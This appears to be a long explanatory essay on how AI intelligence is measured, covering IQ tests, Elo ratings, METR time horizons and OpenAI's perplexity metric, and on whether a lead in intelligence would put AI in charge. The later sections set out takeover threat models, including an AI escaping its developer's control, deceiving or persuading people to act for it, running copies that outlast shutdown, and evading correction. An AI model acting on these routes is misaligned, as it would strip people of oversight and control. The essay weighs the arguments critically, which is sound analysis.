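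AI systems also get repeated attempts, whereas a person normally sits the Mensa test once, with about 43 seconds per puzzle. Tracking AI repeats a question when a model refuses to answer. This probably raises scores only a little, because Tracking AI does not pick the best of several answers. However, its average over seven runs hides how much a model's answers vary. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on 24 November 2026, tests this kind of consistency by repeating and rephrasing simple everyday questions. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models was right every time.

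The tests' maximum scores also limit what the results can show. Both leaders on the public test in April 2026 had 145, the highest score it gives, so their scores don't show which was better. A September headline, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), claims full marks of 151 on a Mensa test. This must be a different test from the Norwegian one, and full marks would again leave the model's limit unknown.

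On the Wechsler test, all six models reached the top score of 19 for general knowledge and for repeating digits. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried to measure ability above that level by using sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with at most nine on the human test. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered every working-memory question correctly.

The researchers could still compare models across the whole benchmark. After allowing for the difficulty of each question, they estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were about 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Such ratios are meaningful in an item-response model, but this one compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with an older AI model, so it does not mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro has 52 times a person's ability.

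### Does the same score reflect the same abilities?

Even an unpublished test with no ceiling might measure one thing in people and another in machines. A test that measures the same thing in each group has what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for AI-specific tests, argues that researchers cannot treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's until they have checked for this.

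The check starts from an assumption about how each answer depends on a hidden trait, such as an ability:

result = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept reflects how easy the question is, and the loading reflects how strongly the result depends on the ability. Researchers estimate these values separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If the two sets of values differ by more than chance would explain, a person and a model with the same score may differ in ability. Metric invariance is a weaker condition that requires only the loadings to match.

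The digit-repetition task shows how invariance could fail. An examiner reads out a string of digits, and a person has to remember it to repeat it. A model receives the digits as text that stays available while it answers, so it only has to copy them. The top score of 19, which is evidence of exceptional memory in a person, is perhaps evidence only of accurate copying in a model.

Vocabulary may be another case. People generally find rare words harder than common ones, but the models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested did about equally well on both. This is weak evidence, because the models got at least 96% of the words right, which left little room for scores to drop on the rare ones.

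The clearest evidence comes from questionnaires, which have no right answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often ask about a trait in opposite ways, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other, so their answers to the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated, at between −0.69 and −0.82. In models the correlation was positive, between +0.61 and +0.81, which means that a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks.

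A model cannot earn a high score on Mensa's puzzles by tending to agree, so these failures do not apply directly to IQ tests. But they show that a test validated on people may measure something else in a model. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also warn against assuming that abilities have the same structure in brains and in models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds the more basic condition that a model should get similar results when testers rephrase the questions or repeat the test. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores of 73 and 145 are much too far apart to meet that condition.

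### A general factor across language models

If models that do well on one test also do well on others, a single score might still summarise their abilities, as *g* does for people. Ilić and Gignac looked for this pattern across 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to a summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores. On average, each test correlated with that factor at 0.81. An earlier analysis of 29 models had found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests.

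There is good evidence for a general factor across language models, but it may not be the same as human *g*. Developers usually train larger models on more data and with more computing power, which tends to improve results on most text tests at once. The factor may therefore largely reflect how much training each model had, whereas differences in *g* between people are not caused by some having read a thousand times as much as others. In addition, many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of one another, so a sample of 591 may contain far fewer independent cases.

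The pattern also differed from the human one in its details. Ilić and Gignac expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Besides the general factor, they found only one other factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

A general factor also doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything. All six models that took the Wechsler test were far better at the verbal tasks than the perceptual ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on both, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was lowest or joint lowest on both, so the two abilities still tended to rise together across models.

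### Ten abilities in place of one IQ

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It reports separate scores for ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities are related. Each ability makes up 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

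| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

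GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and retaining it. A system can have such a gap and still get a high total. With full marks for everything except storing memories, it would score 90%, even if everything it learned was gone by the next day.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this one with breadth. Psychologists drew up the list of abilities before the dispute over AGI began, so a developer cannot pass by choosing only the tests its system is good at. The weights were chosen later, as was the way the tests were adapted to machines. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. The definition does not require a system to cope with conditions unlike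 those it has met before. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition omits six physical or sensory abilities that appear on a fuller list of human abilities.

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini's progress on visual tasks suggests that newer models would score higher, at least on those tasks. But the scale ends at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that far outperformed every person on all ten abilities would also score 100%.

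## Is there a better scale for abilities far above human?

Some measures of AI have a higher ceiling than the AGI score, or no ceiling at all. To do what Son and Gawdat wanted an IQ figure to do, a scale would have to continue above the human range, and a system's position on it would have to give some information about whether people could stay in charge.

### Elo ratings

Chess is the best-measured case of machines being far ahead of people. Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict results from the gap between two players. If one player is rated *d* points above another, their expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is:

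E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players can each expect to score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent can expect about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher can expect about 91%. After each game, players gain points if they did better than the formula predicted and lose points if they did worse.

Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest chess rating any person has held. Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest, such as Stockfish, at roughly 3,600. A program with a lead of about 700 points should score 98%, so Carlsen at his best could hope for three or four draws in 100 games. The gap is approximate because programs now earn their ratings almost entirely by playing each other. Top players largely gave up serious matches against them after the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost one in 2006.

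Elo ratings can rise above the human range because programs can be rated by playing other strong programs. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, then A should be 800 points ahead of C and score 99%. Real games could show that prediction to be wrong, so checking it is the kind of test Michell wanted psychologists to carry out. The Elo formula is the Rasch model in different units, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. Elo ratings likewise have no true zero, so the ratio of Stockfish's rating to Carlsen's, 1.25, is meaningless.

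The ratings measure skill at chess only. Stockfish cannot play draughts or write a contract. The rules of chess also determine who won, even if nobody watching understood the moves, but most intellectual work has no such rules. Some websites give chatbots Elo-style ratings by asking users which of two answers they prefer. When users cannot judge the quality of either answer, they may choose the more persuasive one.

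An AI's lead in chess is also not evidence that people have lost control of it. Stockfish plays better than Carlsen, but anyone can still close the program. Researchers have also used Elo gaps in contests between an overseer and the system it checks. Those gaps do bear on control, at least within the contest.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers every kind of task in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as:

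Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment. The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate.

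The term 2^(−K) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that can be described by a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore raises its score most by doing well in many simple environments, though it needs some success in complicated ones to get close to the maximum.

Unlike IQ, this measure has a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward. "Twice as intelligent" would mean twice the weighted expected reward. But no agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in each environment. If people scored 0.25, a machine could be at most four times as intelligent. It could be 10,000 times as intelligent only if people scored 0.0001 or less.

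Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. The length also depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can change agents' scores so much that the measure is "entirely subjective".

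The formula has no term for whether the agent's goals suit anyone else. An agent that collected its rewards while resisting every attempt to stop it could score as high as one that let people switch it off.

### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Researchers do calculate two broader measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as item-response theory does for people and test questions. This lets Epoch compare models that have few tests in common. For example, it can compare an old model with a new one if a middling model shares an easy benchmark with the old one and a hard benchmark with the new one.

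Epoch scores AI models on a scale it chose so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 130 and GPT-5 would get 150. GPT-4 scores about 126. In September 2026, Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* gave OpenAI's flagship model of the same name a score of 167. These scores look like IQs, but they aren't based on a norm sample. GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore slightly smaller than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

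The index can keep rising as long as someone can write harder tests and check the answers. That could become difficult well above the human level, except in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can do some of the checking. The index also averages abilities that differ greatly in how much they affect whether people can stay in charge. Getting better at biology questions could raise it as much as getting better at breaking into computers.

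METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time instead. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the first version of METR's test, published in 2025, had 107 problems. One of them, a payment-processing program, took human experts nearly 24 hours on average.

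GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because when a model completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data for fitting the curve.

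Time has a true zero, so a 12-hour horizon is exactly twice a 6-hour one. But a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as able. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since retyping a thousand records takes a person all day and a computer a moment. Marcus praises the care put into the problems but considers the premise of the graph flawed. He also criticises people who used results on programming problems to make forecasts about most intellectual work.

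METR can add longer tasks, but people have to complete them to establish how long they take. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings of 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, seven doublings would take about 20 months, and METR would then need to employ experts for a year to time a single task. Just as nobody has a mental age of 10,000 years, a task that no person could ever finish has no human completion time.

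Time horizons matter somewhat for control, because a model that can do two days' worth of human work in one go leaves its overseer with more to check at once than a model that does ten minutes' worth. But the horizon measures only how often the model succeeds, not whether the overseer would notice if it did something harmful along the way.

### Perplexity as "model IQ"

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* attributes the piece to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that laboratories should compare their models by perplexity and base shared limits partly on it.

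Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers take text that was held out of the model's training, look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

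Suppose a model gave the first token a probability of 90% and the second 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.11 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.86. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.4 equally likely options. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

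Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes OpenAI's figures, which start at 0.99, as perplexity scores. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so they must be log-perplexities, as Pachocki labels them. The table assumes natural logarithms because Pachocki also calls the measure cross-entropy loss, which developers normally compute with natural logarithms. In base 2, 0.99 would correspond to a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69. The fourth column gives the typical probability of the correct token, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

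| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
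| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The typical probability of the correct token rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the original ChatGPT and one that solves open problems in mathematics. Easy tokens make up much of any text, and even a weak model predicts them well. Other tokens are harder. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, a model has to know or work out that the answer is 408. Improvements on a few tokens like these may reflect a large gain in ability but barely change the average.

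These figures could be converted into almost any multiple. The model at 0.76 has a perplexity about 20% lower than GPT-3.5's, which over a file of 1,000 tokens makes the correct text about 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable. Neither number measures how many times more intelligent the newer model is.

The scale also has no useful human reference point. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. AI systems therefore passed people on this measure before they could hold a reliable conversation. A model can keep improving at prediction after that, but its score doesn't show when it overtakes people at anything else.

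### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He links abilities to scores only after the fact, and grants that nobody could have predicted that those abilities would appear at those scores. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

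Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, questions how much of the improvement in mathematics is due to lower perplexity. Both improved over time, but so did almost everything else about the models, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other. He still considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures, and wants other laboratories to publish their perplexity figures.

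Another weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Reasoning models also write out long chains of thought before they answer. This makes them far more capable but, as Pachocki acknowledges, does not lower their perplexity.

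OpenAI's own data show how large this gap is. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores. Yet between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Epoch index rose by 24 points and the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years. Perplexity then fell quickly in 2026, from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automated research.

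Comparisons between laboratories are harder still, because the score depends on the text being predicted. OpenAI's "model IQ" measures how well a model predicts what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki chose this snapshot because OpenAI relies most on those numbers, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2.

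Different texts would give different scores. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) reports that three small models usually had lower perplexity on mathematics than on other material, although the mathematics appeared harder to learn. Formulas follow strict rules, so even a model that could not solve the problem can easily predict many of their symbols.

Log-perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for both. If one divides the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that laboratories report bits per byte, which converts the total to bits and divides it by the file's size in bytes. Both models would then score about 0.29.

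Microsoft has published one comparable figure. Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because Microsoft had access to that data and uses the same tokens as OpenAI. Suleyman called this a special case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability.

Tokens may even distort the comparison between OpenAI's own models. The company switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, and part of the flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 would come from the vocabulary change. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026, which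 came later.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample from one codebase could be misleading. For example, if newer models had trained on more code of a similar style, their scores would improve faster than their general ability. Results from several laboratories on several kinds of text would help settle the question.

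Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found a different problem. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), they studied models that had to copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type can copy some very long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on that string is close to zero. Log-perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so one mistake in a long string barely changes it. If a model is certain and correct about 999 tokens but gives the last correct token a probability of 0.1%, its log-perplexity is only 0.007. In experiments with a small custom model and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the log-perplexities for the two strings also moved closer together as the strings got longer, while the chance of copying the second string correctly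 fell sharply.

Perplexity rewards well-judged confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99% confident, while another answers 85% correctly and is always 85% confident. By the formula that Veličković and colleagues use, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.47 and the second 0.42. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* presents DeepMind's caution alongside Pachocki's proposal, but the DeepMind paper came out months before the proposal. The paper's results are a good reason not to rank two similar models by perplexity alone, but they are weaker evidence against the broad trend across many models that Pachocki relies on.

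Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, such as an arbitrary name for a variable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That is plausible, but it means that equal steps on the scale are not equal gains in ability, and that the score may barely change when the models are changing most.

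Perplexity doesn't measure a model's aims or anyone's ability to stop it. The score describes a base model, before the later training that shapes much of how the finished system behaves. Two companies could start from equally good base models and produce one system that accepts correction and another that evades it. Pachocki expects models in the next range to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them. If he is right, a low score would still be a useful warning that a model's behavior may be harder to judge, but he is extrapolating from earlier models.

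## Would a large lead in intelligence put AI in charge?

Capability scores don't measure power, but many people who expect humans to lose control infer it from the size of AI's lead. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. A party that is far more capable than another gains far more power to shape events.
3. When the two parties want different things, the more powerful one decides.

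If all three are true, people will not be in charge when they and the AI systems disagree. How often they disagree depends on whether developers can set the systems' aims. Most of the dispute below is about power, because a highly intelligent party may lack power, and even a powerful one may not be free to decide.

### From Turing to Musk

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. But in a lecture in Manchester at around the same time, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

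The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, explained how the lead could become large. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good believed that human survival depended on building the first of these machines early, but he added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore thought people might stay in charge with the machine's help.

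The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of the book for general readers, uses lions instead. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people hunt them and keep them in zoos.

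One objection is that lions would quickly kill a lone person who had no tools. Alexander replies that a superintelligence would arrive within human civilisation and could use it by manipulating people or computer networks. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum. This is weak evidence because Alexander chose one extraordinary success and left out all the clever designs that nobody adopted. Nakamoto also needed many other people to decide that the currency was worth using.

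The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the comparison with apes the gorilla problem. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, he asks why people should end up better off than gorillas if they create something much more intelligent than themselves. He warns that a capable system could be dangerous without malice if its objective leaves out human welfare.

Musk reasons the same way in *Elon Musk on AI*, where he expects the gap between AI and people to be larger than the gap between people and chimpanzees. (The transcript has "AI and chimpanzees" where he must have meant humans and chimpanzees.) He still thinks the most likely outcome is an "age of amazing abundance". People could lose control and still be well looked after, so Musk's conclusion about who would be in charge does not settle whether the result would be bad.

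In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compares living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger, and points out that people generally keep pets they can physically restrain. But a tiger can kill its owner without being in charge of anything, so the comparison supports the claim that AI is dangerous more than the claim that it will rule.

### How people came to dominate other animals

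Intelligence alone did not put people in charge of gorillas. Human brains were about as large 50,000 years ago as they are now, but people then had far less power over other animals. The main changes since then are in how many people there are and how much they have learned from one another. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. There is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent, but they did not know how to prepare the local plants properly.

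Chimpanzees can learn from each other too, but without language they pass on very little. A person who takes an antibiotic benefits from the work of thousands of strangers, most of them dead. Comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain therefore exaggerates how much power comes from intelligence.

But AI systems have these advantages too. Developers train them on a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of human culture. There can also be many of them. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model around the clock, each working ten times as fast as a person. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the copies would do as much work as about 4.2 million employees. The company could add another copy whenever it had a spare computer, without the 20 years or more it takes to train a human expert.

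The comparison with apes has a bigger flaw. Chimpanzees never designed, trained or housed humans, so they never had the kinds of power over humans that people begin with over AI. AI developers choose what a model learns from, test it before release and run it on computers that people own. They can delete a model that fails its tests, and they can turn off the power, as Turing suggested.

Developers could lose their head start. A bank that used AI to run its payments would lose money every minute the system was off, so its managers would hesitate to stop it. Switching off one computer also wouldn't stop a copy of the AI on another. We can't use the history of apes and people to predict how well developers will guard their advantages, because apes had no such advantages.

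### When the less intelligent party leads

The most intelligent people in a country, such as its best scientists and mathematicians, rarely lead its government. Intelligence probably helps a little. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians had scored above the national average on the army's cognitive tests. But winning office also takes ambition, allies and luck, and even a brilliant person has only one vote and can be in only one place at a time.

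This example is not very reassuring about AI. The differences in ability between people are small compared with the lead that Musk expects, and a system that can run thousands of copies doesn't need to recruit people to do its work. It could advise every minister in a government at the same time. The point about ambition still applies to AI, since a system that could gain power might not seek it.

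Officials also direct scientists who understand far more about the work than they do. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and managed physicists who included several Nobel laureates. Seventy of the project's scientists signed a petition in July 1945 urging the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. The government dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities the next month. Although the scientists knew how to make the weapon, the officials controlled the money, the sites and the army, and had the legal authority.

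Those sources of power do not depend on how intelligent the scientists are, so they could still work against a much cleverer party. But officials also relied on being able to check one physicist's advice with another. That gets harder as the gap in intelligence grows, because the only advisers able to judge one AI system's work may be other AI systems, perhaps copies of the same model with the same faults. Speed also makes supervision harder, because a committee that meets once a month can supervise a laboratory that takes years to build something but not one that finishes between meetings.

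The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby cannot argue with its mother or threaten her, but she gets up at night when it cries because she cares about it.

Hinton's example still holds if the gap is wider, since a mother is already far more capable than a newborn. It also holds if the AI is copied, as long as every copy cares as much as the original. But how the baby fares depends on the mother's aims, which the baby did not choose. The baby also isn't in charge of her in the full sense, because it cannot veto a vaccination or replace her. The example shows that the weaker party can be safe, and can even get much of what it wants, while someone else makes the decisions.

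### What intelligence cannot speed up

A lead in intelligence also matters less if extra intelligence achieves less and less. Weather is a clear case. It is a chaotic system, meaning that small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of today grow quickly into large errors about next week. If errors double every *D* days, the number of days that a forecast stays useful is:

T = D × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

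If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. In the real atmosphere the gain is even smaller, because errors about small features such as single clouds grow faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit of forecasting at around two weeks, so no amount of intelligence will make it possible to predict in January whether it will rain on a particular afternoon in June.

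However, a system can steer something that it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by measuring the temperature and reacting. An AI system that watched markets or public opinion minute by minute could respond to each change as it happened. Unpredictability may reduce AI's lead in long-range planning, but it hampers people at least as much.

Experiments set another limit. As Kelly argued about particle colliders, thinking faster doesn't make the equipment faster. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, and AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

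1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Faster thinking does not shorten a five-year trial of a heart drug. If thinking takes half of a project's time and AI does it 1,000 times as fast, the project finishes only about twice as fast. Even if thinking takes 90% of the time, the gain is less than tenfold.

The formula assumes the experiments stay the same, but a better scientist might need fewer of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message", in which very fast thinkers work out an alien world's physics from scraps of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a real example that supports both sides. It predicts in minutes shapes that could take a laboratory months or years to determine, but it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured over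 several decades.

Slow experiments would protect people best if an AI system needed new drugs or new physics to gain power. They would do much less to slow a system that gained power by writing software, trading or talking to people, because it could test its ideas on a computer or in conversation within seconds.

An article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that Good's cycle of self-improvement can't run away, because almost every real process reaches a point where it can't improve further. Such a limit probably exists, but that is no reason to expect it to be near the human level. Chess programs kept improving until they were about 700 rating points ahead of the best human player.

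### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reject the inference that greater intelligence leads to power. They say that people's abilities come more from their mastery of tools, including AI, than from their biology. On this view, a better AI system also makes its users more capable, so comparing the system with a person without AI help is misleading.

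They also think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. To run a hospital, a system needs records, licences and the staff's cooperation, and it cannot get these by redesigning its own software. For this reason, they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They add that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error in such forecasts comes from events nobody could foresee. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misread their claim, which was about trained people with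 good data and tools, not the limits of the brain. Settling the disagreement will take evidence, which forecasting tournaments could provide.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating AI as continuous with past technologies merely because its effects arrive gradually. It also denies that AI is just a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor say the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, but "should be" is a recommendation that companies may ignore. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords, a budget and permission to hire contractors has removed several of those limits itself, without the agent having to outwit anyone.

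Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a more drastic answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though nobody can say how, just as a spectator can be sure that the chess engine Stockfish will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. They say it would not need a body, because it could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical work. The book includes a fictional scenario in which an AI escapes its developer's control, obtains money and uses people in this way.

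The comparison with chess is fair about prediction, but a chess game starts with equal forces. Without its queen, Stockfish would normally lose a slow game to a grandmaster. People start with a similar advantage over AI because they control nearly all the factories, armies and power stations. They can also refuse to play, for example by not connecting a system to anything important. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the real world has far more possible moves than chess, including some that people have never thought of, and that companies keep giving parts of people's advantage to AI. These points make their conclusion possible, but to be certain of it, we would need to know how large a handicap a given lead in intelligence can overcome, and nobody has measured that outside games.

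### Persuading people

Researchers have measured some of the ways ability might turn into influence. One is persuasion, which matters because a system that could talk people into things would not need any other power over them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and first published its results in June 2026.

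In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then matched each of them at random with an AI model or a human persuader for a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further the other groups moved towards the proposal than the control group did. The AI figures are approximate because they are calculated from the differences between the AI and human groups.

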